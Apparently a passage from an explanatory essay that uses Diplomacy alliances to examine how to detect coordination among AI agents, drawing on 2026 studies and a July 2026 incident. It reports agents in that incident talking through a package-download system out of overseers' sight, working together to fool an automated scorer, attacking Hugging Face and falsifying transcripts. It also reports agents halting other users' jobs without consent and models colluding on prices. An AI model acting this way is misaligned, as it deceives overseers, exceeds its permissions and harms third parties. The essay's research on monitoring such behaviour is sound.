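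The researchers did not control who tested or fixed the program, so the 84% is not a measured causal effect. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each run's final score. It had to support every positive label with a quotation, but the score could still have influenced what it looked for.

The changes to the teams are better evidence because the researchers assigned them. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code.

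These teams show that a group's choices can differ sharply from those of its members acting alone, but not that the team was a collective agent with a preference for saving money. Under the causal-abstraction test, such an agent's choices would have to change sensibly when treatment became cheaper or missed cases became more costly, and the experiment kept both costs fixed.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

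*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different users and compete for a limited resource. This setup is closer to Diplomacy than a software team is, because members of a software team share an employer. The study compared a *coordinator*, a single agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. This is like comparing one person playing England, France and Russia with three people who each play one of them and try to cooperate.

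The 77 scenarios came from four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and a group order or booking. The table gives scores for two of the five models as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
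| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

An observer could easily mistake these failures for betrayal. Another agent overrode the special request in 65% to 77% of team episodes, depending on the model. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of episodes it acted before the message entered its context. When failed episodes were rerun, Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of ordinary reruns and in 73% of reruns that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages. A message log therefore has to show both when an agent sent a promise or request and when the recipient read it.

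Some interference was deliberate. When agents shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this interference usually had better total scores than episodes of the same scenario without it. A high joint score is therefore poor evidence that the agents agreed, because one agent can raise it by overruling the others.

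The clinic results also complicate the idea of cutting off communication to test for a coalition. On the same scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without private messages and 70% of the time with them. The agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar. Likewise, in Diplomacy, if England and France kept cooperating after a researcher blocked their messages, that would not prove they had one controller, since they might be coordinating through the board.

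Paliskara and colleagues point out that the coordinator also has every user's information in one place. The gap between coordinator and team therefore reflects both divided control and divided information. In the clinic scenarios where information arrived over several calls, for 80% of the patients the team failed, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the relevant facts, so missing information was usually not the whole problem.

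### Copies that match without an agreement

Agents can act alike simply because they run on the same model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had nine copies of a model choose at the same time between two servers. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. Each agent's only goal was to finish its own job, and none could see the others' choices. The group would do best if at least six chose A and at least two chose B.

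In each of 24 groups, all nine copies of GPT-6.1 Sol chose server A, so each group completed six jobs and left server B idle. Three of the other four models also sent nearly every request to A. The agents had received identical prompts and reached the same answer.

The researchers then added a number to each prompt without explaining its purpose. Groups of nine copies of Sol completed an average of 5.12 jobs when all the copies had the same number and 7.25 when each had a different number. The two conditions used the same prompts overall, divided among the groups differently, and about 74% of requests went to A in both.

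This experiment shows that a shuffled comparison can be badly wrong when the agents are copies. If each agent independently chose A 74% of the time, all nine would choose A in about 1.6 of 24 groups. In the shared-number condition, all nine chose A in 17 groups. An observer who did not know about the number would have strong statistical evidence of coordination among agents that never communicated.

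The same problem weakens the evidence for an alliance in Diplomacy. In the earlier example, two French supports raised the probability of an alliance from 0.20 to 0.90, because France would give each support with a probability of only 0.05 if its interests merely ran parallel to England's. If the players are copies, France can often anticipate England's move because it would choose the same one. If this raises the probability of each support without an alliance from 0.05 to 0.20, two supports raise the probability of an alliance only to 0.36.

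Parallel interests are harder to rule out here because copies share an incentive, a way of interpreting the position, and a sense of which option is obvious. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a theory of *focal points*, which are options that stand out enough for people to choose them without consulting each other. It treats players who find the same things salient as a separate case. Two copies may both choose Holland over Denmark without exchanging a message.

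A better baseline would come from copies of the agents that face the same position but cannot communicate. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often agents made each choice for a given prompt, then predicted the results of new groups by assuming that the agents chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the average number of completed jobs differed from the prediction by only 0.056. Replaying a Diplomacy position without messages would give the same kind of baseline for England's and France's orders.

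Changing the players is useful but less conclusive. Giving players different private numbers spread out the choices of Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but had no significant effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. Replacing one copy with a different model may not end the matching either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of language models that set prices, finds that mixing models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

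Copies might also match on purpose, since a model that expects its copy to reason as it does can coordinate with it without either promising anything. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) has models try either to match or to differ from another player, which may be a copy or a person. Comparing the four conditions can help distinguish matching out of habit from matching deliberately.

### A group that formed by itself

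In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to keep isolated found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the records at OpenAI. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

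Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. Parallel interests could explain much of their cooperation, since a trick that worked for one agent would help the others. The agents also made explicit commitments, assigned work and developed shared signals for stopping or claiming a job, which is direct evidence of agreements.

Some agents went further and ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of success but would give the others useful information. An agent whose run ends can't use what the group learns, so its own task does not explain the choice. In Diplomacy, this sort of sacrifice would distinguish a joint goal from separate ones. But recruiters often approached agents with little budget left, and told one that it had no score left to lose. Such an agent gives up little, like a French player who supports England just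 before France is eliminated. A researcher could test how committed an agent was to the group by copying it at the moment of the request and varying its remaining chance of success.

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes the group as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its projects and conventions outlasted individual agents, and some agents treated its expectations as reasons to act. However, it had no settled membership or single decision-making procedure, so it would fall short of List and Pettit's standard. Grinbaum warns against explaining the whole group by its most visible leader. One agent, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments but was not the main coordinator of the attack.

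### From the Diplomacy board to deployed agents

The four explanations for matching orders in Diplomacy, and the methods for separating them, also apply to deployed agents. However, several conditions that make these methods workable in Diplomacy do not hold for deployed agents.

**Unknown membership.** Diplomacy has seven named players, who form 21 pairs. The 1,200 agents on the message board form 719,400 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 36,000 of them by chance. The observer also has to decide who belongs to the group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which some read the board, some posted and some joined the attack. Sharing a platform is not enough to make agents a group. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks on MoltBook, a social network with over two million AI agents, and found that most posts received no reply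 and that the agents rarely combined what they knew.

The rules of Diplomacy limit each unit's orders and determine their effects. An agent with access to a computer has no such fixed set of actions. It can write a program, change a file or ask another agent for help. An observer cannot list everything the agent could have done instead, so it is difficult to calculate how unlikely its action would have been without an agreement. There may also be no equivalent of a support order, which names the unit it is meant to help. Monitoring is easier in narrow settings such as a shared computing budget, where the software can record which agent changed another agent's job.

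Full-press research assumes that players make their deals in the recorded messages, but the agents in the July incident communicated through a system that OpenAI provided for downloading software packages. Someone reading only the official message channels would have seen many apparently isolated agents develop the same plans, and might reasonably have concluded that this happened because they were copies of the same models. To tell whether hidden communication or shared models explains the similarity, an investigator could run some copies without any shared systems, including storage and caches, and check whether they still develop the same plans.

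Transcripts of AI agents can be less reliable than a Diplomacy archive, which contains the orders the players actually gave. In the July incident, agents learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and the investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed. An observer who relies on such records may infer the plan that the agents wanted a scorer to see. Logs on systems the agents cannot alter, such as the servers receiving their requests, would provide an independent check.
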